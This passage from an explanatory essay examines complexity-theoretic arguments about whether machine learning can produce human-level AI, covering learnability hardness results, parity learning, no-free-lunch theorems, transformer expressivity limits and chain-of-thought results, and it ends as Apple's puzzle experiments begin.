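The same difficulty affects attempts to prove that a machine *has* reached human level. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, the demonstration will come before any formal proof that it is human-level.

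### Looking for unlearnable behaviour

Another way to repair the proof would be to leave most of human behaviour undefined and look for a part of it that is provably unlearnable. People can follow instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can learn to predict from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues give this idea some support when they write that cognition is generally assumed to be Turing-complete, meaning that a person with pen and paper could in principle compute anything computable.

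Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is limited. They need pen and paper, so it matters whether the data include what they write. If the data include these intermediate steps, the learner may be able to learn each one separately. If not, the task may become impossible for uninteresting reasons.

His example is the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a secret string of random bits. Suppose the message is 1011 and the secret is 0110. The sender flips the message's bits wherever the secret has a 1, and writes down 1101. Because all 16 possible secrets are equally likely, all 16 possible outputs are too. A learner who doesn't have the secret has at best a one in 16 chance of predicting the output, no matter how much computing power or past data it has. This is an example of unlearnable human behaviour, but people can't predict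 it either, and an AI wouldn't need to predict it to be human-level.

As Guerzhoy points out, a hard set of examples therefore needs to be interesting in its own right. Some examples less artificial than the one-time pad also have missing steps, such as published solutions to mathematical problems, which often leave out the failed attempts and rough work that produced them. A defender of the proof could try to show that learning to solve such problems from the published solutions alone is intractable. That would be a substantial result, but it would concern one kind of data, and a developer could respond by recording more of the working.

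Guerzhoy also suggests that people may mostly carry out algorithms that are known or close to known ones. For example, a person who multiplies large numbers on paper follows a procedure that textbooks explain and programmers have coded. Guerzhoy thinks the learning problem is very likely tractable if the training data contain that code. He concedes that nobody has written code that produces human-like behaviour in general.

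Even an interesting hard set might not rescue the theorem, because AI-by-Learning measures average success over all situations. Suppose 1% of situations belong to the hard set, and chance is 25% everywhere. A program that is right 60% of the time elsewhere and no better than chance on the hard set would be right 59.65% of the time overall, which is far above the bar. To make the hard set matter, AI-by-Learning would have to require success in every important kind of situation. This might be a better definition of general intelligence, but it would give up the low bar that makes the theorem look so strong.

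### Finding the right bias

Any repaired proof must also account for inductive bias. Guerzhoy appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no learner is better than all others on arbitrary problems, but for any particular computable function, a good model exists. A learner with a suitable inductive bias might quickly find a human-like program even if a blind search would be hopeless. His example is the convolutional network, whose inductive bias suits photographs.

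Guerzhoy says that this isn't directly an error in the 2024 proof, which already covers methods with every kind of bias for arbitrary distributions. Bias becomes a problem when the claim covers only human behaviour, because the proof would then have to show that no bias makes the restricted task tractable. Showing that existing neural networks have the wrong bias would not be enough.

The sceptics have a reasonable empirical argument that a suitable bias might exist without anyone ever finding it. Guerzhoy accepts that this could happen with AGI, but denies that mathematicians have proved that it must. He adds that whether a machine can learn general patterns from experience depends on what the universe is like, so anyone who says it can't be done in our universe needs evidence about it. He thinks the history of physics is relevant to whether a machine with suitable biases could learn to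 predict physical processes.

### Do current systems beat chance?

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing AI systems fall short of even the theorem's low standard. One can check this inference using only a language model's average loss. The following calculation does so, and appears in neither their main argument nor Guerzhoy's critique.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats per token (nats are the units of loss when using natural logarithms). Its typical probability for the token that actually came next, measured as a geometric mean, is then e⁻², or about 0.14, though the probability varies from token to token. A program that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives each one a probability of 0.00002 and has a loss of 10.8 nats. The model's typical probability is nearly 7,000 times as high.

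In AI-by-Learning's terms, the situation is the preceding text and the behaviour is the next token. The program A samples one token from the model's probabilities. Its chance of writing the same token as the person is the ordinary average of the model's probabilities for the tokens people actually wrote. An ordinary average is never smaller than a geometric mean, so A matches the person at least 13.5% of the time. The person's token is by definition something a person might write, so A picks a human behaviour at least that often, and more often when several continuations are acceptable.

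Chance level depends on how many tokens people might write. If they might write any of 500 out of 50,000 tokens at a given point, chance is 1%. The 13.5% figure alone is enough to beat chance as long as people might write fewer than about 6,700 of the tokens. If someone might follow almost any text with almost any token, as a defender could argue, chance would be close to 100% and the test could no longer distinguish people from random number generators.

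Much simpler programs can pass too. "The" makes up about 5% of the words in ordinary English, so a program that always writes "the" matches the actual word about that often, compared with 0.002% for a program that picks uniformly at random from 50,000 words. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a program is humanlike, and the language model's success doesn't show that it is close to general intelligence. But it does show that an inference is flawed if it implies that no such system can pass.

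Single tokens may be too small to count as behaviour, so suppose each behaviour is a passage of 100 tokens. If a model has a 1% chance at each token of writing something no person would write, it completes the passage without such an error 37% of the time. Choosing 100 tokens uniformly at random would almost never produce a passage that a person might write. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but a model with a much higher error rate could still easily beat chance.

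Guerzhoy suggests that the 2024 paper may rely implicitly on an analogy with n-gram models, older language models that predict the next word by counting what followed the same few words in their training text. He reads the paper as assuming that modern models also need an exponential amount of data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences, so an n-gram model's training text will contain very few of them, and the model has little basis for predicting what follows a new one. A neural network uses the same parameters for all sequences, so what it learns from one can improve its predictions for another.

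None of this refutes the Ingenia theorem, which concerns arbitrary distributions as n grows. One model's success on one kind of text at a limited length is compatible with it. *A Note On Tractability and AI* discusses a related objection to using complexity theory to study the mind. The objection is that the theory's standard model of a computer has unlimited time and memory, whereas human intelligence and real computers have finite capacity.

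The calculation does count against the claim that every existing system must fail. Van Rooij and colleagues exempt "trivially simple situations", but predicting text is hard to count as one, because 1,000 tokens of preceding text take about 15,600 bits to specify. They also can't easily argue that language is too small a part of human behaviour to count, because they say elsewhere that learning a capacity such as language is intractable too. Their remaining option is to say that models will stop beating chance at some greater length, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this of human text in particular.

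### The argument from evolution

Guerzhoy's argument from evolution targets a broader sceptical claim than the Ingenia theorem, that no physical process could tractably produce language users if P ≠ NP. He offers two possible conclusions, that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He considers the first more plausible because some computer scientists do believe it, though the view is unpopular among them.

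A simpler solution is to give up the claim that producing language users is intractable. Evolution could then have succeeded without an exponentially unlikely event, even if P and NP differ. Understood this way, the argument gives a reason to doubt the sceptics' claim but no evidence about whether P equals NP.

The sceptics could point out that evolution dealt with only one case of limited size. They could also appeal to a selection effect, which Guerzhoy himself mentions. Even if language users arise on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone who discusses the question lives on a planet where they arose. The existence of people on Earth therefore can't show by itself that they were likely to appear.

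Defenders of the Ingenia theorem can also answer that evolution's success doesn't contradict it, because the theorem concerns methods that find a program from samples of what people do. Evolution had no such samples to learn from, since people didn't exist yet. Natural selection kept variations that helped organisms survive and reproduce, and human language emerged along the way.

Children are a better comparison, because a child hears and watches other people for a few years and comes to speak and behave much as they do. The theorem allows Ingenia to use any method, including one with an elaborate built-in bias. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, the child's brain would be such a method, so a defender can't set children aside by saying that evolution prepared their brains for this and they don't learn from samples alone. At least one learner therefore succeeds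 on human data at the scale of a human life. Nobody knows how to write down the bias that makes this possible, or whether training a neural network on text can provide a substitute.

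## Which learning problems are provably hard, and why does training still work?

Some rules are provably hard to learn efficiently from examples. The theorems make different assumptions about what the learner sees and what kind of answer it may give, and a small change in either assumption can make a hard problem easy.

### Valiant's definition of learnability

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed what became the standard definition of learning from examples, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The learner is given a class of possible rules and examples labelled by one of them. It must produce its own rule, called a hypothesis, that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source, but it may fail to do so with probability up to δ. A class is efficiently learnable if a single polynomial-time method succeeds for every rule in the class and every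 distribution of examples.

Some learning problems remain tractable even when the learner must succeed on every distribution. One is learning a linear threshold rule, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Each labelled example gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that this makes threshold rules learnable on every distribution. The same method can learn rules that also give weights to combinations of up to d inputs, in time that grows roughly as nᵈ, where n is the number of inputs. Many decision trees and logical formulas have this form.

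### Training a three-node network

A network may be able to represent a rule even though no fast method finds the right weights. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988; journal version 1992), Blum and Rivest proved that training can be hard even for a very small network. Its n inputs feed two hidden nodes, which feed one output node, and each node computes a linear threshold rule. Given a list of labelled examples, it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights classifies them all correctly.

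Their reduction starts from Set-Splitting, a problem about dividing a set of elements into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, name a different starting problem, 3-dimensional matching, but the original proof doesn't use it.) Suppose there are three elements, and the listed subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The reduction turns them into these training examples:

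- 000 is positive.
- 100, 010 and 001, which stand for the three elements, are negative.
- 110 and 011, which stand for the two subsets, are positive.

Suppose the output node accepts an example only when both hidden nodes do. Then at least one hidden node must reject each negative example, and the elements whose examples a node rejects form a group. The division into {1, 3} and {2} gives a solution. One hidden node accepts when −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ is above −½, so it rejects only the examples 100 and 001. The other accepts when 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ is above −½, so it rejects only 010.

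No weights work for an invalid division. Suppose elements 1 and 2 are in the same group, so that one node outputs yes for 000 but no for 100 and 010. The total for 000 is zero, so the node's threshold must be negative, and the weights of x₁ and x₂ must both be at or below it. Their sum is then below the threshold, so the node also outputs no for 110, which is a positive example. The right weights therefore exist exactly when a valid division does. Blum and Rivest add six more examples, on three extra inputs, to exclude other ways of combining the hidden nodes.

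The theorem applies to getting every example right on the worst possible list of examples. Blum and Rivest report that J. Stephen Judd had already proved that getting two thirds of the examples right can also be NP-complete, though for larger and less regular networks. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* (1995), DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag extended the hardness result to a three-node network whose nodes respond gradually. They also observed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed.

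A different network can remove the difficulty. Blum and Rivest consider a version of the three-node network whose output node computes XOR, so it outputs 1 when exactly one hidden node does. Training this version is also NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But exactly one hidden node outputs 1 when the product of two weighted sums is negative, and multiplying out that product gives a weighted sum of single inputs and products of pairs of inputs. A single threshold node that receives the inputs and their pairwise products can therefore fit any examples the three-node network can fit, and linear programming finds its weights. For 50 inputs, the single node needs about 1,300 weights.

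### Short answers and long ones

Theorists call learning proper if the hypothesis must have the same form as the rule that produced the labels, and improper if the hypothesis can have any form a computer can evaluate quickly. Many NP-hardness results apply only to proper learning.

For example, consider rules of the form "(a and b) or (c and d)", which have two terms. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that learning such rules is NP-hard if the learner must answer with a rule of the same form. However, the same rule can be multiplied out into four clauses:

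(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)

A learner allowed to use this longer form can start with every possible clause of one or two entries and delete each clause that a positive example violates. Fifty variables give only about 5,000 clauses. The true rule's clauses are never deleted, so the remaining list fits all the examples.

The Ingenia theorem depends on a result by Hirahara that lies between proper and improper learning, because it allows the hypothesis to be any program but limits its length. Extending the theorem to programs 1.01n times as long as the shortest perfect one would prove that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. Whether this is true is one of the central open questions in complexity theory.

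In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) study a version of the problem that allows a few wrong labels, and find that its difficulty depends on how long the hypothesis may be. They use ℓ to measure how much extra information a program would need to generate the data. Learning remains NP-hard even when the hypothesis may be almost ℓ times as long as the shortest good program. When the allowed ratio is a sufficiently large fixed multiple of ℓ, learning is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions, on which much of cryptography depends, are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs.

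The billion-parameter network described earlier is too long even for the unproven factor of 1.01n. If a 1,000-bit program explains some data whose inputs are a page long, the network is 16 million times as long as the program. That factor would allow it to be only about 24,000 times as long.

Allowing longer hypotheses makes it easier to fit the data, but the fit is then weaker evidence that the hypothesis is right. By the calculation used earlier for 1,000-bit rules, a 16-billion-bit hypothesis would have to agree with more than a trillion independent examples before that agreement guaranteed 99% accuracy on new ones.

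### A parity hidden in 50 bits

Parity is a clear case where the learning method matters more than the amount of data. Each example is a random string of 50 bits. Its label is 1 if a secretly chosen subset of the 50 positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, or about 10¹⁵.

Parity rules are the linear functions in Hirahara's proof, so Gaussian elimination, a linear algebra method, finds the subset in roughly 50³, or 125,000, steps. Fifty examples are sometimes enough to identify the subset, and with 60 the chance that more than one subset fits is below one in a thousand.

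A learner that relies on averages does much worse. It might measure how often the label equals the seventh bit, or how often it equals the parity of bits 3 and 8. Michael Kearns introduced such measurements, called statistical queries, in 1993. They are almost useless for learning parity because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings. A candidate with 24 of the 25 positions right therefore scores the same as random guessing, and testing subsets one at a time could take 2⁵⁰ queries.

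Better-designed queries can test many subsets at once, but the number is limited. Suppose each query returns an average to within a tolerance τ. Because different parities are uncorrelated, at most 1/τ² subsets can shift the average by more than τ from its value if the labels were coin flips. When the answer is within τ of that value, the query rules out only those subsets. With a tolerance of 0.01, that is at most 10,000 subsets per query, so the learner needs about 10¹¹ queries, each averaging over about 10,000 examples. A smaller τ reduces the number of queries but requires more examples for each, so the total work remains around 2⁵⁰.

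Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss on a batch of examples. In the parity problem, a small network can represent the rule and 60 examples are enough to identify it, but gradient descent fails to learn it. The essay *The subset parity learning problem* gives an informal proof, which shows that for almost every hidden subset, the part of each update that points towards the subset is exponentially small compared with the random noise from sampling.

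The essay's claim that this applies to any architecture trained by gradient descent is slightly too strong. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent on one example at a time, with sufficiently precise arithmetic, can imitate any efficient learner. Their construction uses a network designed for that purpose, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training would find a 50-bit parity.

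Wrong labels cause trouble for linear algebra too. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, errors accumulate as Gaussian elimination adds equations together, and a sum of 25 equations is right only 50.2% of the time. With 50 bits, a computer can still succeed by trying many random batches of 50 examples, since about one batch in 200 has no errors. With 1,000 bits, the chance that a batch of 1,000 has no errors is around 10⁻⁴⁶. The fastest known methods do better but still take nearly exponential time, and some encryption schemes rely on this problem being hard.

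### Showing the working

The same parity becomes easy to learn if the examples include intermediate results. Suppose the hidden positions are 3, 17, 29 and 41, and a string has the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1 at those positions. The running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The first is the bit at position 3, and each later one is the XOR of the previous result and one new bit.

The learner can now find one step at a time. Even if the subset has 25 positions, each running parity depends on at most two values from among the 50 original bits and up to 24 earlier results. That leaves at most 2,701 pairs to test per step, or fewer than 70,000 tests in all. The correct pair predicts the next result every time and a wrong pair predicts it about half the time, so averages are enough to tell them apart.

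Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2023) that gradient descent can train a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, in polynomial time to compute hidden parities if the training data include the intermediate results. Their theorem extends to other tasks that break down into a modest number of steps, each depending on only a few earlier results.

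This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the working contains information that a learner using averages can't get from the final labels. Someone has to provide the working, but people often write it down in textbooks, proofs and computer programs, so human text can be much easier to learn from than a list of questions and answers.

*The subset parity learning problem* also points out that a trained language model might solve a parity puzzle without learning it by gradient descent. The model was trained on mathematics texts, so it could recognise the puzzle and apply linear algebra to the examples. A trained model may therefore be able to solve problems that gradient descent could not learn from examples of those problems alone.

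### Functions built to be unlearnable

Cryptography provides the strongest hardness results, because they hold even when the learner can use a hypothesis of any form and any practical size. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into an output that looks random to anyone without the key. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions.

Such a function is unlearnable because a fast learner that could predict its outputs could also be used to distinguish it from a truly random function. The test would train the learner on examples from one of the two functions, without knowing which, and then check its predictions on new inputs. No learner can beat 50% on a truly random function, so a clearly better score would identify the pseudorandom one. But a pseudorandom function is secure only if no efficient test can distinguish the two, so no fast learner exists for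 a secure one.

Goldberg and colleagues compare five increasingly modest goals for a general learner and show that secure cryptography rules out all of them. The weakest requires a learner to do only slightly better than chance, and only on typical rules. But each goal covers all rules that a polynomial-size circuit can compute, including encryption, and they note that more restricted learning tasks are "more likely to admit efficient algorithms". Rules that look much simpler can also be hard to learn. According to *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), researchers have ruled out improper learning even for formulas that join "and" terms with "or", like the two-term example but much longer. Those results assume that certain random logical problems are hard on average.

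In 2008, Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed the known obstacle to deriving such results from P ≠ NP alone. The usual kind of reduction, which fixes all its queries in advance, cannot prove that improper learning is NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a series of complexity classes built on NP, and most theorists believe that its levels are distinct.

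### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems are about limits on data, so they hold even for a learner with unlimited computing time. *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) gives a precise version using the VC dimension of a class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. If a learner sees no more than half that many examples, then for some rule in the class it has at least a one in seven chance of getting at least an eighth of new cases wrong.

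In the proof, each of 2m inputs gets its label from a coin toss. A learner with m examples has seen at most half of these inputs, and its guesses about the others are right half the time, so its average error is at least a quarter. Since this is an average over all labellings, at least one labelling must give an error that large. The class of all rules on 50 bits has VC dimension 2⁵⁰, so the theorem applies to learners with up to half that many examples, or about 560 trillion.

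In 1996 David Wolpert concluded that all learning methods have the same average error on inputs they have not seen, if every way of labelling those inputs is equally likely. Suppose each of the eight three-bit strings is labelled 0 or 1, and a learner knows the labels of four of them. There are 16 ways to label the other four, and whatever the learner predicts for any one of these strings is correct in eight of those 16 ways.

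This conclusion depends on giving every possible world equal weight. Sutherland replies that "the world is not uniformly random" and that experience shows that some kinds of hypotheses work better than others. She shares Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia theorem and points out that a person who answered "banana please" to everything would be easy to imitate.

### Why training often succeeds

Real data have structure, and training provably works for some kinds of structure. The perceptron, a neural network from 1958, is a single threshold node that adjusts its weights after each mistake. Suppose some setting of the weights separates the two classes of examples with a gap of at least γ on either side of the boundary, and no example is further than R from the origin. A theorem from 1962 then guarantees that the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is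 100 mistakes, however many inputs the perceptron has.

Parity has no such gap, and a model that finds only some of the relevant bits still predicts no better than chance. Language seems to be different, because a model can lower its loss by learning which words are common, then which words tend to occur together, and then something about grammar and meaning. *The subset parity learning problem* suggests that gradient descent needs a path like this, where a model can build an algorithm from simpler pieces that each reduce the loss. This explanation is plausible, but it hasn't been proved for language.

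Making a model larger also helps training. A model with more adjustable numbers than training examples can often fit the examples exactly, much as a system of equations with more unknowns than equations usually has a solution. In 2019 Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches zero training error on a two-layer network if it is wide enough. Their proof needs networks much wider than those used in practice, but practical networks often reach almost zero training error too.

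Fitting the examples does not guarantee success on new ones. The 2012 ImageNet classifier had about 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images, far too few images for the guarantee based on hypothesis length to apply. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced image labels with random ones and found that standard networks could memorise them, although the networks could not predict random labels on new images. The same networks did well on new images when trained with the correct labels, so their size and training method cannot explain this success without the structure of the data.

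Many functions fit the training data but are useless, so training must have an inductive bias toward useful ones. When a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear model with a standard loss provably and gradually approaches the boundary with the widest gap between them. For large networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Certain designs work well on images or text, but researchers cannot yet derive this from a description of the data.

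Finally, developers don't need a perfect answer. Blum and Rivest's problem is to decide whether a network can get every example right, whereas developers stop training a language model when its loss is low enough for the model to be useful. Accepting an approximate answer helps when a partly correct model is already useful and further training can improve it. It doesn't make every problem easy, since predicting a pseudorandom function even slightly better than chance is hard.

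### If NP were easy on average

A 2025 result goes in the opposite direction, from easy computation to powerful learning. It builds on Ray Solomonoff's 1960s proposal to predict the next item in a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the sequence so far and giving shorter programs more weight. This method eventually predicts any sequence that a computer program can generate, but no computer can carry it out exactly, because it requires the length of the shortest program that produces a given string, which no algorithm can always compute.

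Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) prove in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that if every problem in NP were easy on average, an efficient algorithm could predict the output of any efficient randomized program without knowing the program. The number of observations it needs would grow in proportion to the program's length. For a 1,000-bit program, on the order of a million observations would bring its predictions within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90% of positions.

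A proof that no efficient method can learn to predict all efficient sources would also prove that NP is hard on average, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. This limits what sceptics can hope to prove, but it is not a reason to expect that such a method exists, since most cryptographers expect NP problems to be hard on average.

Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without any unproven assumption, that a fixed family of polynomial-time algorithms can predict the next bit of any source, to any constant accuracy, if some efficient algorithm can. They show that the sources that can be predicted this way are exactly those that an efficient program can compress, block by block, almost as much as theoretically possible. This bears on the search for an inductive bias that suits human behaviour, because if any efficient method can learn to predict human text in their sense, a known algorithm can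 too. They concede that their algorithm may be too slow for practical use.

Training a language model is closely related to compression. An outcome with probability p takes about log(1/p) bits to encode, so a lower loss means a shorter code. Hirahara and Nanashima cite earlier experiments in which deep networks compressed their training data very well, even counting the size of their parameters. Those experiments suggest that real data are far from the unpredictable worst case, but they cannot show how much further prediction can improve.

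### Does hardness limit useful intelligence?

Some critics argue that even if training can produce a capable AI, complexity theory limits what it could do. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen describes and rejects this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The critics reason that most important problems are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent could solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals. It would therefore gain only slightly greater rewards, which would have little effect in the long run.

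Gwern disputes every step of this argument. He argues that worst-case hardness matters little if typical instances are easy or an approximate answer will do. For example, researchers have solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 stops exactly, and for one with 1,904,711 stops they found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows markings on the floor.

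A small advantage can also matter a lot when competitors repeat the same task. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 with a leading chess program's 2016 rating of 3358. At that gap, the program has an expected score of about 94% in a single game, but a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, notes that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers. To outdo people, a machine would only need better rules of thumb than theirs, not an efficient solution to every NP problem. In Go, for example, working out who would win from an arbitrary position with perfect play is almost certainly intractable on large boards, but programs beat the best human players.

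This is a convincing argument against a general ceiling at the human level, but hardness still matters for particular tasks. If standard cryptographic assumptions are correct, even a very intelligent machine could not decrypt a properly encrypted message by computation alone. Gwern would reply that spies usually steal the key or break into the device instead. That works only when there is a workaround, and there may be none for long-range weather forecasting. Designing a better AI could also be so hard that even a very capable machine makes slow progress. The theorems don't settle this, because nobody has stated that task as a mathematical problem whose difficulty anyone could measure.

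## Is a trained language model too limited a computer to reason in general?

Even if training could find the best possible parameters for a network, the network might be the wrong kind of machine for general reasoning. Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models into five types, which make these claims about human-level language:

- **Uncomputable:** no computer could produce it.
- **Intractable:** a computer could produce it in principle, but would take far too long.
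- **Unlearnable:** a computer could produce it in reasonable time, but a language model could not learn to do so from a feasible amount of data.
- **Beyond the model's capacity:** a language model could not represent the necessary computation, whatever its training.
- **Not computation:** producing it isn't a computational process, so expecting it from a computer is a category error.

The Ingenia theorem is about finding a suitable model through learning, while the capacity argument is about what a model can compute once found. Sceptics don't always say which they mean. For example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models can't do the symbolic reasoning that human-level language requires. Guerzhoy reads this as a claim either that current designs lack the capacity or that symbolic reasoning is intractable for every neural network.

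### Gödel's theorem and the frame problem

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no ordinary computer can do what human minds do. He relied on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that, for any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules can't prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so can't be following those rules.

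The main reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960, is that the mathematician has to assume the rules are consistent. A machine following the rules can also prove that the statement is true *if* the rules are consistent. To do better than the machine, people would have to know that whatever rules govern their own thinking never lead to a contradiction, and people often contradict themselves. Like people, a language model can also produce claims it can't prove.

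The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) is about the frame problem, the problem of working out which beliefs to revise when something changes. Moving a cup changes where the cup is but not the colour of the walls. But if the cup was holding down a letter by an open window, the letter could blow away. Any belief might be relevant, so the number of combinations of beliefs to consider doubles with each extra belief.

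The general problem is intractable, but people don't solve it exactly either. They often overlook consequences, so a machine would only need rules of thumb as good as theirs. Guerzhoy therefore classifies Fodor's argument as a claim that human-level language *may* be intractable.

### A fixed number of layers

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result. All positions go through a layer at the same time, which makes training fast on parallel hardware. But the model uses the same number of layers to produce each token, whether the question is easy or hard.

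Theorists compare this with a circuit, a network of simple gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a depth that doesn't grow with the input. These circuits can use threshold gates, which check whether at least or at most a certain number of their inputs are 1.

Such circuits can do more than one might expect. For example, two layers are enough to find whether a 50-bit string has an odd number of 1s. In the first layer, 25 gates check whether the string has at least 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 49 ones, with one gate for each number, and another 25 check whether it has at most each of the same numbers. Exactly 25 of these 50 gates output 1 if the number of ones is even, and 26 do if it is odd. The second layer is a single gate that checks whether at least 26 of them output 1. Two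 layers would also be enough for a million bits.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that the number of bits in each of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. This assumption is reasonable, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. If the number of bits stays constant regardless of input length, the model can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. AC⁰ provably excludes deciding whether most of the bits in a string are 1.

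TC⁰ probably excludes many problems that must be solved step by step. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and you have a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person can easily track the ball by reading the instructions in order. But if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as most theorists believe, no transformer that answers immediately can track it through lists of every length. Under similar conjectures, such a transformer also can't always solve systems of linear equations or work out whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another.

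These exclusions are conjectural because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. They also concern exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, so a transformer with many layers could still handle short lists. The TC⁰ limit is therefore compatible with the universal approximation theorems, under which neural networks can represent almost any function. Those theorems apply to inputs of a fixed size and networks as large as necessary, whereas the TC⁰ result keeps the number of layers fixed while the input grows.

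Experiments show a similar weakness. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that small transformers trained on rearrangements of five items were right only about 20% of the time, no better than guessing, when they answered immediately. In *Think Fast* (2026), the best models could reliably follow chains of only five or six links without writing anything down.

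### Writing out the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit doesn't apply to a model that reads its own earlier output. In the cup puzzle, a model could write down the ball's position after each instruction. Each new position depends only on the previous one and a single instruction, so a few layers are enough for each step. Intermediate results also make parity easier to learn, but in the cup puzzle they increase what the model can compute even with ideal parameters.

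In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of written steps. With results from other researchers that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, the picture is as follows:

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
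| Proportional to n | Any task that needs only a fixed number of memory states, such as the cup puzzle, and some harder ones |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. At each step, the transformer writes down what the machine does. The transformer has no tape, so it must work out from this record which symbol the machine reads next. Suppose the machine starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left. Adding up the moves shows that it is now at cell 1. It was last there on its second step, so the cell holds the symbol the machine wrote then. Attention can both add up the moves and look up the earlier step.

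*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that allowing more steps keeps increasing the range of problems that can be solved. For example, some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 steps but not with about n. Unlike the exclusions from TC⁰, this result doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

The theorems simplify real models. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer design. However, Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with the standard form of attention can imitate any Turing machine. Some older proofs needed unrealistic precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one in which the network stores the Turing machine's entire memory in the digits of its internal numbers, so the number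 of digits has to grow with the memory.

The amount of computation required is a more serious difficulty. If a problem of n tokens takes n² steps to solve, the model must write 100 million tokens to solve a 10,000-token problem, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is "likely intractable in practice". The theorem also shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them. The capacity argument therefore fails against models that write out their reasoning, unless sceptics add a claim about computation or learning.

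### Apple's puzzle experiments

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested how well language models use their written steps. The researchers gave four kinds of puzzle to models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

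One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. An attempt failed if it included any illegal move.

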